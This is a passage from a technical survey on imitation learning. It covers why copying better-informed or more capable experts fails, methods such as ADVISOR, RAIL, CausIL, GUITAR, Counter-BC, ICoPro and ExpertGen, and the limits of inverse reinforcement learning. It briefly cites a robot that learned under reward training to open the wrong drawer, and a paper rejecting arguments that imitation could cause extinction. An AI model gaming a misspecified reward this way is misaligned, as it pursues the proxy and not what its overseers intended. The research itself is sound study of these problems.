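An expert who never makes a mistake can still be a bad one to copy. Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The expert knows which door it is and opens it. The learner does not know, but it can look before choosing, which reduces its total reward by 0.1.

The expert doesn't need to look, so a perfect copy never looks either. The copy opens each door half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while the best learner looks first and earns 0.9. The *imitation gap* is the performance that a copy loses because the expert acts on information the learner doesn't have. The gap here is 0.5. Even the best learner loses 0.1 of this because it has to look, and the other 0.4 is lost by copying.

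The remedies for noisy labels don't help. More recordings would only show that the expert opens each door half the time, and a greedy copy that always picks the same door is still right only half the time. With DAgger, the expert would name the right door at the start of every run and never tell the learner to look. A language model trained to state facts it does not know is in a similar position. The oracle in decoder training also knows the goal, but there the learner gets some information about the goal from the user's neural activity.

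### Why the copy guesses

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2021) proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that when several situations look the same to the learner, the policy with the lowest log loss averages the expert's action probabilities across them. In the two-door example, that policy picks each door half the time.

Averaging can do much more harm in a longer task. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with a goal at one end, where the learner starts in the middle and sees only nearby squares. Suppose each end is 20 squares away and the learner sees one square in each direction. The best learner walks to one end and turns back if the goal is not there, which takes 39 steps on average. A learner that copies an expert who knows the goal's location steps left or right at random until it can see an end. This takes 361 steps on average, plus another 20 to reach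 the goal.

A less informed expert can therefore be a better one to copy. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, Weihs and colleagues (2020) trained learners to imitate experts that could see different distances. Learners did almost as well as possible when the expert saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly further. However, the largest differences in view did not consistently produce the worst learners.

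### Copying only where a copy is possible

Engineers often train a policy by imitation first and then improve it with rewards. In the two-door game, the reward training would then start from a policy that never looks, so it may take a long time to learn that looking leads to higher reward.

Weihs and colleagues instead decide at every state how much to copy. Their method, ADVISOR, trains a second policy purely by imitation to find out how well the learner could match the expert there. The loss for the main policy is

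w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reward loss), with w = exp(−αd).

Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's action probabilities and those of the second policy, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. Before looking, the second policy can only guess, so d is ln 2. With α = 5, the weight on imitation is about 3%, and the learner relies on rewards to learn that looking is worthwhile. After looking, the second policy can match the expert exactly, so d is 0 and the learner copies the expert's choice of door.

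The researchers tested this on several tasks in which the learner must cross a grid without stepping into lava. In one, the room is dark until the learner presses a light switch, but the expert can find its way in the dark and never presses it. In another, the expert's labels become random near the goal. The researchers also built a game called Poisoned Doors, in which one door always hides a reward of 1 but needs a fixed ten-digit code, while the other three hide one reward of 2 and two penalties of 2, in random order. The expert knows which door hides the 2, but a learner that imitates it can only pick one of those three doors at random, and loses two thirds of a point on average.

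Each score below estimates the best result from trying ten random settings of one kind of method. A learner without the expert's information can average at most 1.

| Task | Rewards only | Copying only | Earlier combinations | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, ordinary | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Lava, with light switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Lava, random labels near goal | 0 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
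| Poisoned Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1.00 |

In the ordinary lava task, the learner can see nearly everything it needs to copy the expert, so ADVISOR adds little. In Poisoned Doors, a learner trained only on rewards learns to avoid the three risky doors but never finds the code for the other door. ADVISOR probably does better because the code is always the same, so the learner can copy it from the expert once it has chosen that door.

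The results were more mixed in realistic 3D buildings. When the learner knew the goal's coordinates, it reached the goal in 88.2% of attempts with ADVISOR and 79.0% with rewards alone. When the learner had to search for a type of object, ADVISOR was ahead early in training (22.7% against 11.1%) but finished slightly behind (29.9% against 31.6%).

ADVISOR reduces the weight on imitation wherever the learner cannot match the expert's labels, whatever the reason, so it also copes with random labels. It does not protect against an expert whose consistent errors the learner can copy. It also needs a reward, and the learner still has to try looking before it can discover that looking increases its reward.

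### Training the teacher to suit the student

If the teacher is itself a trained policy, engineers can change the teacher instead. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, train it to use only information that the student can also obtain:

1. The teacher acts, while a recorder stores what the teacher and the student would each observe at every moment.
2. Two networks, called encoders, turn these observations into lists of numbers. Training makes the two lists agree when they come from the same moment and differ when they come from different moments.
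3. A policy learns from rewards, using only the teacher's list. This step is not allowed to change the encoders.
4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat. The student then uses the finished policy with its own encoder.

The student's encoder cannot determine the prize's position from what the student sees. If the teacher's list contained that position, the two lists would differ, so training removes it. The teacher then has to look as well, which lowers its reward from 1 to 0.9, but the student can copy the teacher exactly.

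An earlier method, SITT, penalises the teacher for actions that the student finds hard to copy. In the two-door game, the teacher would start looking only if this penalty were larger than the 0.1 deducted for looking, so the result depends on how large the engineers make the penalty.

Mammadov and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks. In Corners, only the teacher knows which corner of a grid is the target. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees obstacles on all sides and the student only those in front. In CollectHealth, the teacher knows where boxes lie in a room, while the student has a camera. In QuarterCheetah, the student controls a running robot but sees only half of the picture. The table shows how well the students did, as success rates for the first three tasks and total reward for the last:

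| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| Rewards only, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1824 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2510 |

A student trained without a teacher did better than the cloned and DAgger students on three of the four tasks. RAIL improved on that student only in the two tasks that used camera images. The encoders also had to stay fixed in step 3. When they could change, training on rewards put the teacher's private information back into its list, and the student's success in Corners fell to 28%.

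To check that the other methods had failed because the students lacked information, the researchers repeated the experiment with students that had it. Cloning, DAgger, SITT and a fourth method that combines rewards with imitation all reached 100% in the first three tasks. In QuarterCheetah they finished within 145 points of their teachers. This is strong evidence that missing information caused the failures, although in CollectHealth the change also spared the student from interpreting images. QuarterCheetah isolates the effect of missing information better, because the students still worked from images but could now see the whole image. The cloned student's reward there rose from −268 to 2113, close to its teacher's 2187.

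RAIL needs a reward and a retrainable teacher, so it cannot be used with a human expert or a fixed planner. ADVISOR can use a fixed expert, as long as the expert can be queried during training. The RAIL experiments did not include ADVISOR, so it is unclear which works better when either could be used.

### Learning the wrong reason

A learner may also find a substitute for the information it lacks. Suppose that in the building where the expert demonstrates, a doormat lies in front of the prize door 90% of the time. The expert ignores the mat, but a greedy copy learns to follow it. The copy earns 0.9 without looking, the same as the best learner. In a building where mats lie at random, the copy earns 0.5, while a learner that looks still earns 0.9. Neither tests nor more demonstrations in the first building would reveal the problem.

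*Causal imitation learning* tries to work out what the expert would do if somebody moved the mat. This is easy if a cleaner sometimes moves it at random, since the expert's choices in those games do not change with the mat's position. The cleaner is an example of an *instrumental variable*, something that changes what the learner observes but has no other connection to the expert's action. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) lists two methods from 2025 that depend on finding an instrumental variable, one by Zeng and colleagues and one by Shao and colleagues.

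Their own method, CausIL, uses two imperfect clues about the hidden cause instead. Suppose a faulty detector indicates the right door 80% of the time, and the recordings also show where the mat lay an hour earlier. Among the games in which the mat is now on the left, the recordings might show the following:

| Mat an hour earlier | Detector indicates left | Expert opens left |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% | 95% |
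| Right | 65% | 75% |

A 12-point difference in the detector's readings between the two rows corresponds to a 20-point difference in the expert's choices. Across all games, regardless of where the mat lies, the detector indicates left 50% of the time. That is 15 points below the second row, so the same ratio puts the expert's choices 25 points lower, at 50%. Moving the mat to the left would therefore not make the expert favour the left door. This calculation doesn't require knowing how accurate the detector is. When the hidden cause has more than two possible values, a matrix replaces the ratio.

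The answer is right only under several assumptions:

- The detector responds to the prize and not to the mat.
- The mat's earlier position has no effect of its own on the expert's choice.
- The two clues together carry enough information to distinguish every possible value of the hidden cause.
- Every value of the hidden cause sometimes occurs with every observed state, so the prize is sometimes on the right when the mat is on the left.

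Recordings alone cannot confirm most of these, because they concern something that nobody recorded.

CausIL then chooses the action that the expert would take most often across all values of the hidden cause. In the two-door example, this amounts to guessing, so the policy earns 0.5 in every building. It ignores the mat but still lacks the information the expert uses to choose a door. In the first building, it does much worse than a policy that follows the mat. Bo and Ghassami likewise consider ordinary cloning sensible when nothing changes between training and use.

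Cloning becomes risky when conditions change. In simulations, a policy that used a noisy measurement got worse when the sensor's errors changed, while one that ignored the measurement got worse when the link between the observed state and the hidden cause changed. CausIL stayed stable in both cases. Results were similar with real vital signs from intensive care patients, with blood lactate as the hidden cause. But the recordings did not include the doctors' decisions, so the researchers generated decisions from a rule that fits their model. The test therefore does not show whether the model's assumptions hold for real doctors.

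### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

Now suppose the learner can see where the prize is, but the door is heavy. The expert pushes it open. The learner is too weak to do this, but it could turn a crank instead, for a penalty of 0.1. It earns nothing if it copies the push and 0.9 if it turns the crank.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar argument in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, but otherwise the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural measures, the robot resembles the person most closely if it fails every time.

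The reversed form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises actions the expert would avoid, favours a robot that always fails over one that sometimes stacks the blocks slowly. Because the person fails 5% of the time, the robot that always fails has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3. The robot that sometimes stacks slowly has an infinite divergence, because the person never does that. The ordinary form, used in cloning, is infinite for every policy the robot could follow, since none can reproduce a fast success, so it cannot rank them. A measure that treated slow and fast stacking as nearly the same would favour the slow success, but somebody has to decide that speed matters less than whether the blocks stay up.

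Christiano concludes that a system trained by imitation may still do things its user wouldn't do. When it can't copy the user exactly, its behaviour depends on how it approximates a copy. He suggests maximising something instead, such as a reward inferred from the person's behaviour or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces what was intended. He calls this sensible but would still like to repair direct imitation, because maximisation has its own problems, as with the robot that learned to open the wrong drawer.

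Engineers could also limit the demonstrator to the learner's abilities, for example by having a person operate the robot by remote control. The recordings would then contain only movements that the robot can make. An exact copy may still be impossible because, as Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, two robots of the same model can differ through wear and manufacturing flaws. Another option is to limit imitation to small pieces of behaviour that the learner can reproduce exactly.

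In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. Their conclusion is compatible with Christiano's example, since a robot that always drops its blocks is useless but not dangerous.

Christiano was less worried about differences in information. He expected the learner to handle them by predicting what the person would do, given what the learner can observe. In the two-door game, the learner would predict that the person is equally likely to choose either door.

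### Guarantees when no policy matches the expert

Learning theorists call a problem *misspecified* when none of the policies available to the learner matches the expert. This can happen when the learner lacks the expert's information or ability. Foster and colleagues' horizon-independent guarantee then no longer applies, and minimizing log loss can select a poor policy even with unlimited data.

Suppose an expert always takes the same action in the same state, and each run lasts 1,000 steps. The learner must choose between two policies that sample their actions. Policy A matches the expert in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% it gives the expert's action a probability of 1% at every step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 98% at every step of every run. Log loss averages 46 per run for A and 20 for B, so minimising log loss leads to B. Yet practically every run of B contains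 a mistake, compared with about one in a hundred for A.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out how much of this loss is avoidable. They measured the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's, and compared it with that of the best available policy:

- With log loss, the learner's distance can be about H times the best one, where H is the number of steps, and in the worst case there is no limit.
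- A modified loss keeps the factor to roughly H, provided the expert reveals its probabilities. No method that adds up a separate loss for each step can do fundamentally better, even if it can question the expert as DAgger does.
- A method that compares whole runs can reduce the factor to a constant, but it is impractical to compute.
- For a simple class of sequence models, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor, assuming that a standard conjecture in cryptography holds.

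If the best policy has a squared distance of 0.0001 and H is 1,000, multiplying the squared distance by H gives 0.1. When scores run from 0 to 1, this raises the limit on how far the learner's score can fall below the expert's from 0.01 to about 0.32.

These results measure how closely the learner matches the expert, so even a constant factor would not lead the learner to look behind the doors. A policy that guesses reproduces the expert's run half the time, while one that looks never reproduces it.

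Learning to perform well by other means can be much harder. Suppose a lock with a 20-digit binary code replaces the crank. The learner can ask the expert how good each key press is, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. But the expert would just push the door open, so every press gets the same answer, and the learner may have to try all 2²⁰ codes, or about a million. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a theorem by Jia and colleagues showing that, in the worst case, the number of questions or trials grows in proportion to the number of available policies, which can be as large as 2^H. This holds even if the learner can restart a simulator from any state.

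Efficient learning therefore needs extra structure. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose a condition called *approximate policy completeness*, which requires that, in the states the expert visits, the learner can always improve on its current policy almost as much as if every action were open to it. The crank meets this condition because a learner that is doing nothing can gain 0.9 by turning it, compared with 1 for a push. The lock does not, because a push would gain 1 but no single key press gains anything unless the rest of the code is already right.

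Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between two steps. It looks for a reward that scores the expert above the learner, then trains the learner to earn that reward, restarting it from recorded states instead of always from the beginning. With unlimited expert data, the learner's shortfall is at most

Hε₁ + H²ε₂ + H√(ln|R| / n).

Here ε₁ is how far the policies fall short of completeness, ε₂ is the error in each round of policy training, |R| is the number of rewards the algorithm considers, and n is the number of rounds. More training shrinks the last two terms but not the first. For the crank, H is 1 and ε₁ is 0.1 if the reward is the prize minus any costs. That 0.1 is the difference between the expert's 1 and the learner's 0.9. The analysis does not account for whether the learner can recover from mistakes, which matters in tasks where a single mistake is fatal.

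The choice of restart states also matters. A robot that cannot jump as high as a person gains little from practising a basketball dunk next to the rim, because it will never reach that height by itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend restarting from states that a policy with the learner's own abilities can reach. They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where the learner could not follow the expert's whole route. Of the methods that practised in the maze, only GUITAR solved the version with the greater mismatch. However, its restart states in these tests came from the best policy available to the learner, which engineers would not normally have before training.

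The result also depends on which rewards the algorithm can choose from. If they depend only on whether the door opens and how much effort that takes, turning the crank scores highest. If they can also depend on how the door opens, the algorithm can choose a reward for pushing. Every policy available to the learner then scores zero, so the reward doesn't favour turning the crank, just as the reward in Christiano's example doesn't favour the robot stacking its blocks slowly.

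## Can a learner recover what the demonstrator meant, or do better?

A learner that knew what a demonstrator was trying to achieve could ignore the demonstrator's mistakes and find its own way to the goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out from the demonstrator's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing. This is difficult even when the demonstrator is choosing between only two options.

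### One choice, several explanations

Suppose a person picks A over B 80% of the time. A common model of imperfect choice is the logistic rule,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B))),

where β measures how reliably the person's choices follow their values. At β = 0 they choose at random, and with a large β they nearly always pick what they value more. A rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

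β × (value of A − value of B) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The data fix only this product, which leaves very different explanations open:

| β | Value of A minus value of B | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.139 | 10 | Strongly prefers A but chooses carelessly |
| 13.9 | 0.1 | Barely prefers A but chooses carefully |
| −1.39 | −1 | Prefers B but tends to pick the worse option |

More recordings of the same choice would measure the 80% more precisely but wouldn't rule out any row. Recording other choices helps a little. If the person picks A over C 94% of the time, the odds are about 16 to 1, and since ln 16 is twice ln 4, the gap between A and C is about twice the gap between A and B. But this assumes that β was the same for both choices, which may be false if the person was tired during one of them.

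Not knowing the scale is often harmless, because doubling every value doesn't change which option is best. The scale matters when a robot has to weigh A against something else. For example, giving up 2 units of value to get A instead of B is worthwhile if A is better by 10 units, but not if it is better by 0.1. Getting the sign wrong is worse, because the robot would then work against the person.

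All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so a learner that only copies does not have to choose between them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that an inferred reward can help with imitation even if it does not match the person's real aims. The reward does have to match those aims if the purpose is to find out what the person wants or to outperform them.

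### Why simpler explanations do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They proved that even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, any reward is compatible with that behaviour. This is because, for any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the same behaviour the observer saw.

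The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an explanation. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
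- The person hates everything they do and always picks the worst action.

Suppose a program outputs a sensible planner and reward. Running that planner on that reward gives the person's behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three absurd explanations. So if the sensible explanation takes a million bits, an absurd one takes at most slightly more. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward also adds almost no length, and the result describes a person with the opposite aims who behaves identically. We therefore can't tell a person's aims from their opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

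Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are much longer than absurd ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation must specify how biased the person is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

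People still often agree about each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. One such assumption is that β is positive, which rules out the last row of the table above. Reddy and colleagues instead assumed that they knew players' goals in some tasks, and used those tasks to infer players' beliefs about a game's physics.

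### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Most methods assume that people plan in a particular way, often by the logistic rule, but people depart from it systematically. Suppose a person can choose a prize of 1 now or a prize of 10 four steps later, and each step of waiting halves a prize's appeal. The later prize feels like 10 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6, so the person takes the smaller one. An observer who assumes that each step reduces the appeal by only 10% will conclude that the later prize is worth less than 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.5.

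*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar case, in which a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. In the paper's simulations, irrational behaviour did far less damage when the observer knew about it than when the observer wrongly assumed the logistic rule.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They constructed a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except for narrow spikes of extra probability at the recorded actions. An observer who knew about the spikes would infer a completely different reward from the same recording than an observer who relied on the model.

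Such a person is unlikely to exist, and Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real person and the model.

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving the error in the model halves the limit. The result requires the log-probability of every action to be a single-peaked curve in the reward's parameters, and c measures how sharply that curve bends. Many natural biases seem to meet this condition, but the paper gives a simple navigation task that does not.

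The researchers tested the result with ten people playing a version of *Lunar Lander* in which the landing pad could be off to one side. Players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers cloned a policy from this play and treated it as the real person. They then changed the assumed model of the player in steps, from near-perfect play towards the cloned policy. The closer the model got to the cloned policy, the more accurately they could infer the pad's position. That position was the only unknown part of the reward, so the test left little room for the ambiguities described above.

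Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Under the logistic rule, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward, measured by how differently the inferred and true rewards rank the possible policies. For example, a person who picks A 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to one who picks it 49.9% of the time, but the rule assigns them opposite preferences.

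A slightly wrong assumption about how people discount the future can also cause a large error. Suppose entering a room gives a reward of 900 and leaving it one step later gives a penalty of 1,000. A person who discounts by 10% a step values the later penalty at 900, so they are indifferent to entering. An observer who assumes a discount of 9% values the penalty at 910 and expects the person to avoid the room. If the person enters anyway, the observer infers an extra reward of 10 there. At the person's real discount of 10%, that extra reward makes the room worth 10 instead of nothing. If everything else in the task is worth about 1, a robot that uses the inferred reward with the real discount will head for the room above all else. Skalse and Abate proved that any difference between the assumed and true discount rates, however small, can cause such errors, and so can any error about how actions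 change the state. A wrong value of β only rescales the reward, so it is harmless by comparison.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that modelling the demonstrator as perfectly optimal tolerates no error in the model, while the logistic rule tolerates many kinds.

Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measured error, because rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for the same outcome are numerically close but make opposite behaviour optimal. The two sets of results are still compatible. A better model of the person probably helps when only a few features of the reward are unknown, but it isn't guaranteed to help when the reward could be anything. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, provided the restricted set still includes the true reward.

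Practical methods for learning from flawed demonstrations therefore need an extra assumption or extra information. The method for inferring cursor targets, for instance, assumed that users keep the same target for a while.

### Looking for one simple policy near all the demonstrations

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that all the demonstrators are trying to show the same policy, and that their errors make it look more complicated than it is. Their method, Counter-BC, lets the learner replace each recorded action with a nearby one:

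1. It samples possible actions within a distance Δ of the recorded action.
2. It takes the policy's current probabilities for these actions and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives each action a weight w.
3. It adjusts the policy to reduce the sum of −w ln p over these actions, where p is the policy's probability for each.

The loss is low when the policy is confident about one action within the permitted distance, no matter which one.

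Suppose a driver takes three nearly identical bends and turns the wheel by 8°, 12° and 16°. A flexible network trained by ordinary cloning can learn all three angles, including the driver's errors. If the learner may instead differ from each demonstrated angle by up to Δ = 5°, then 12° is acceptable at all three bends. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so training with this tolerance is likely to produce the same angle for all three.

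In simulated tests with real and artificial demonstrators, Counter-BC scored 10% higher than ordinary cloning at a road junction and 39% higher at balancing a pole. It also scored 21% higher on a public dataset of people using a robot arm to move a can. In a car-racing game it scored nearly 25 times as high, probably because the cloned policy barely got the car moving.

Sagheb and Losey then had 20 people steer a robot arm with a joystick to hit an air hockey puck. They trained policies on 10 to 160 seconds of this play, repeating the training and testing 50 times for each method. Counter-BC hit the puck more often than ordinary cloning and two variants designed for flawed demonstrations (p < 0.001 for each). This advantage might shrink with much more data, because ordinary cloning would then average out random errors by itself.

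The method depends on a good choice of Δ. If Δ is zero, Counter-BC is the same as ordinary cloning, and if it is very large, the policy can ignore the demonstrations and give the same action everywhere. In tests with human data, performance first rose with Δ and then fell. Sagheb and Losey warn that performance can fall below that of ordinary cloning, and they recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 when the largest possible action has a size of 1.

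Counter-BC also fails if the demonstrators have different goals, because it will probably learn one goal and drop the rest. Shared errors are another problem, because if all the drivers brake late, "brake late" is as simple a policy as "brake on time" and closer to the data.

### Ranking and weighting the demonstrations

Another approach needs someone who can judge which demonstrations are better. In T-REX, an early method, a person ranks the demonstrations, and the learner looks for a reward function that gives higher totals to those ranked higher. It then uses reinforcement learning to maximise this reward, and can end up performing better than the best demonstration.

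*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) removed the need for human rankings. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, adds increasing random noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the results by noise level, assuming that more noise means worse performance. Suppose a robot running the clone walks 8 m without noise, 5 m with some noise, and 1 m when all its actions are random. A reward for distance fits this ranking, and the robot can then try to walk farther, perhaps 12 m.

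But suppose the clone usually gets stuck against a wall and random movements sometimes free it. The noisy runs are then better, but D-REX still ranks them last, so it may learn a reward for staying at the wall. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that the assumption about noise may fail in complex tasks. It also notes that both methods fix the reward before reinforcement learning starts, which causes problems when the learner reaches states that the demonstrations do not cover. Its own method estimates the skill of each demonstrator in a mixed dataset without human rankings or added noise.

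A learner can also use judgements of quality without inferring a reward, by weighting each demonstration in the cloning loss. Suppose an expert turns the wheel by 10° at a bend and a novice turns it by 30°. With equal weights, minimising squared error gives 20°. Weights of 0.9 for the expert and 0.1 for the novice give 12°, but if the judge confuses the two and swaps the weights, they give 28°.

Sagheb and Losey point out that scoring demonstrations takes time and is subjective. Some methods therefore estimate quality from the data, usually by giving demonstrators more weight in situations where their actions are consistent. One of these was included in the same tests. Judging by Counter-BC's margins over the different methods, the weighted policy scored less than half as well as ordinary cloning at the road junction, but about 7% better on the can task. The tested version was simplified,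 and the original might have done better because it also uses information about which person gave each demonstration. Consistency is also a poor guide when people share a mistake, since the method then gives them the most weight where they are all wrong.

### Starting from a small trusted dataset

Engineers can sometimes check a few demonstrations carefully but not thousands. Sagheb and Losey describe several methods that use a small trusted set to evaluate the rest. One trains a classifier to tell expert behaviour from other behaviour, then uses the classifier's output to weight each recorded action.

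The untrusted set usually contains good demonstrations too, which complicates the classifier's task. Suppose engineers have 50 trusted runs, all good, and 950 unchecked runs, of which 600 are good and 350 are bad. Assume the classifier can distinguish good driving from bad, but not trusted good runs from unchecked good ones. Only 50 of the 650 good runs are trusted, so it gives each good run about an 8% probability of being trusted and each bad run 0%. The good runs score low but still rank above the bad ones, so rescaling the weights solves the problem.

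This no longer works if the trusted runs are unrepresentative. Suppose all 50 took place by day, while half of the good unchecked runs took place at night. A good daytime run now gets 50/350, or 14%, and a good night-time run gets 0%, the same as a bad run. The policy then learns nothing about driving at night. Errors in the trusted set also do harm, because the classifier will give higher scores to demonstrations that contain them.

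### Combining corrections with a task reward

If engineers have even a rough reward for the task, the learner can use it to check the human's advice. Q-OIL did this with takeovers by adding a small bonus for the human's actions to the task reward. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combined a rough reward with occasional corrections in a method called ICoPro, which repeats three steps:

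1. The learner acts, and a person looks at short clips of its behaviour. In each clip, the person can replace one action with a better one.
2. The learner adjusts its estimate of each action's value, Q, until the corrected action beats every alternative by a fixed margin.
3. The learner trains on the rough reward while keeping the corrected actions ahead. In states without a correction, it also keeps its own recent choices ahead, which makes training more stable.

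Suppose the learner values "left" at 5 and "right" at 4, the person corrects its choice to "right", and the margin is 1. The loss is 5 + 1 − 4 = 2, and it reaches zero when the learner values "right" at least 1 higher than "left". The third step also passes this change back to earlier states.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games, with corrections for at most 1% of the learner's steps. A trained program took the place of the human. The table shows average game scores with the larger of two correction budgets, and the "corrections only" column gives the better of two methods:

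| Game | Rough reward only | Corrections only | ICoPro | The correcting program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Frostbite | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 | 5,648 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |

The combination usually beat either signal alone, and in *Seaquest* it also beat the program that supplied the corrections. That program had learned from the same rough reward, so the results show that corrections speed up learning, but not that they can make up for a misleading reward.

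A smaller test with human corrections provides better evidence of that. Players of *Seaquest* should rescue divers, but the rough reward does not properly account for this. With fewer than 500 human corrections, ICoPro learned to rescue an average of 3.2 divers per game, versus 2.1 for a policy that only copied the corrections and 1.9 for the correcting program. In a highway driving task, ICoPro crashed in 22% of runs, versus 41% for the policy that copied the corrections, and drove slightly faster.

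ICoPro also tolerates some bad corrections. It still performed well when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random, and when half were random it did much better than the program that gave them. The method assumes that the reward and the corrections are wrong in different situations. If the reward favours speeding and the person also likes to speed, neither signal will slow the car down. Jiang and colleagues do not yet have a theory of when the two signals will correct each other.

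### Steering an imperfect imitator towards success

A reward can also be used to choose among behaviours that a policy has already learned by imitation. *EXPERTGEN* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts with demonstrations from simple scripted programs, which move a simulated robot arm safely but often fail. It trains a *diffusion policy* on these demonstrations. Such a policy refines random numbers, or noise, step by step into a short sequence of movements.

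The researchers then freeze this policy and train a second one to choose the starting noise. Its only reward is a signal that the task has succeeded. Different noise produces different movements, so the second policy can steer the robot towards those that work. The movements still come from the frozen policy, so they stay close to the demonstrated ones.

The table shows success rates for four of the eight tabletop tasks:

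| Task | Scripted demonstrator | Imitation only | Reward only | ExpertGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a banana | 56% | 70% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Stack a banana on a can | 27% | 16% | 0.4% | 67% |
| Put an object in a closed drawer | 9% | 0.5% | 0% | 81% |
| Place a strawberry in a bowl | 43% | 7% | 1.5% | 52% |

The learner can therefore do much better than its demonstrator. Reward alone was almost useless, because a robot that moves at random hardly ever succeeds and so has almost no rewards to learn from. Imitation produced rare successes, and reinforcement learning made them common. In a separate set of industrial assembly tasks, ExpertGen succeeded about 91% of the time. Its demonstrations there were recordings of a robot taking parts out of their sockets, played backwards.

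These policies use exact information from the simulator, which a real robot does not have, so the researchers trained camera-based policies to copy them. On a real robot, one of these camera-based policies opened a drawer in 65% of attempts, compared with 10% for a policy trained on the same number of scripted demonstrations. Both lifted a banana in 80% of attempts.

Xu and colleagues also tested deficient demonstrations. When the banana was always on the left half of the table in the demonstrations, ExpertGen's success rate across the whole table fell from nearly 100% to 77%, while that of imitation alone fell from 70% to 39%. Increasing the drawer's friction hardly affected ExpertGen, which succeeded 99% of the time, but reduced imitation's success rate to 31%. Using 50 demonstrations per task instead of 1,000 lowered average success across four tasks to 58%, although 200 worked about as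 well as 1,000.

Steering cannot help if no starting noise leads to a successful movement, so very poor or one-sided demonstrations still limit the result. Steering also depends on the reward, which in these tests came from a simulator that could check directly whether the task had succeeded. A real robot may have to estimate success from camera images, and keeping it close to its demonstrations would not fully protect against errors in that estimate. The robot that learned to open the wrong drawer had sometimes opened it before reward training, so steering could have selected the same mistake.

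## How does the choice of teacher shape a language model?

Training a language model on example answers is behaviour cloning. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) likewise classify fine-tuning on human demonstrations as imitation learning. The teacher may be the public web, a specialist, a weaker model or a model of the same kind, and a student can learn things from each that the developer never meant to teach.

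### Human text

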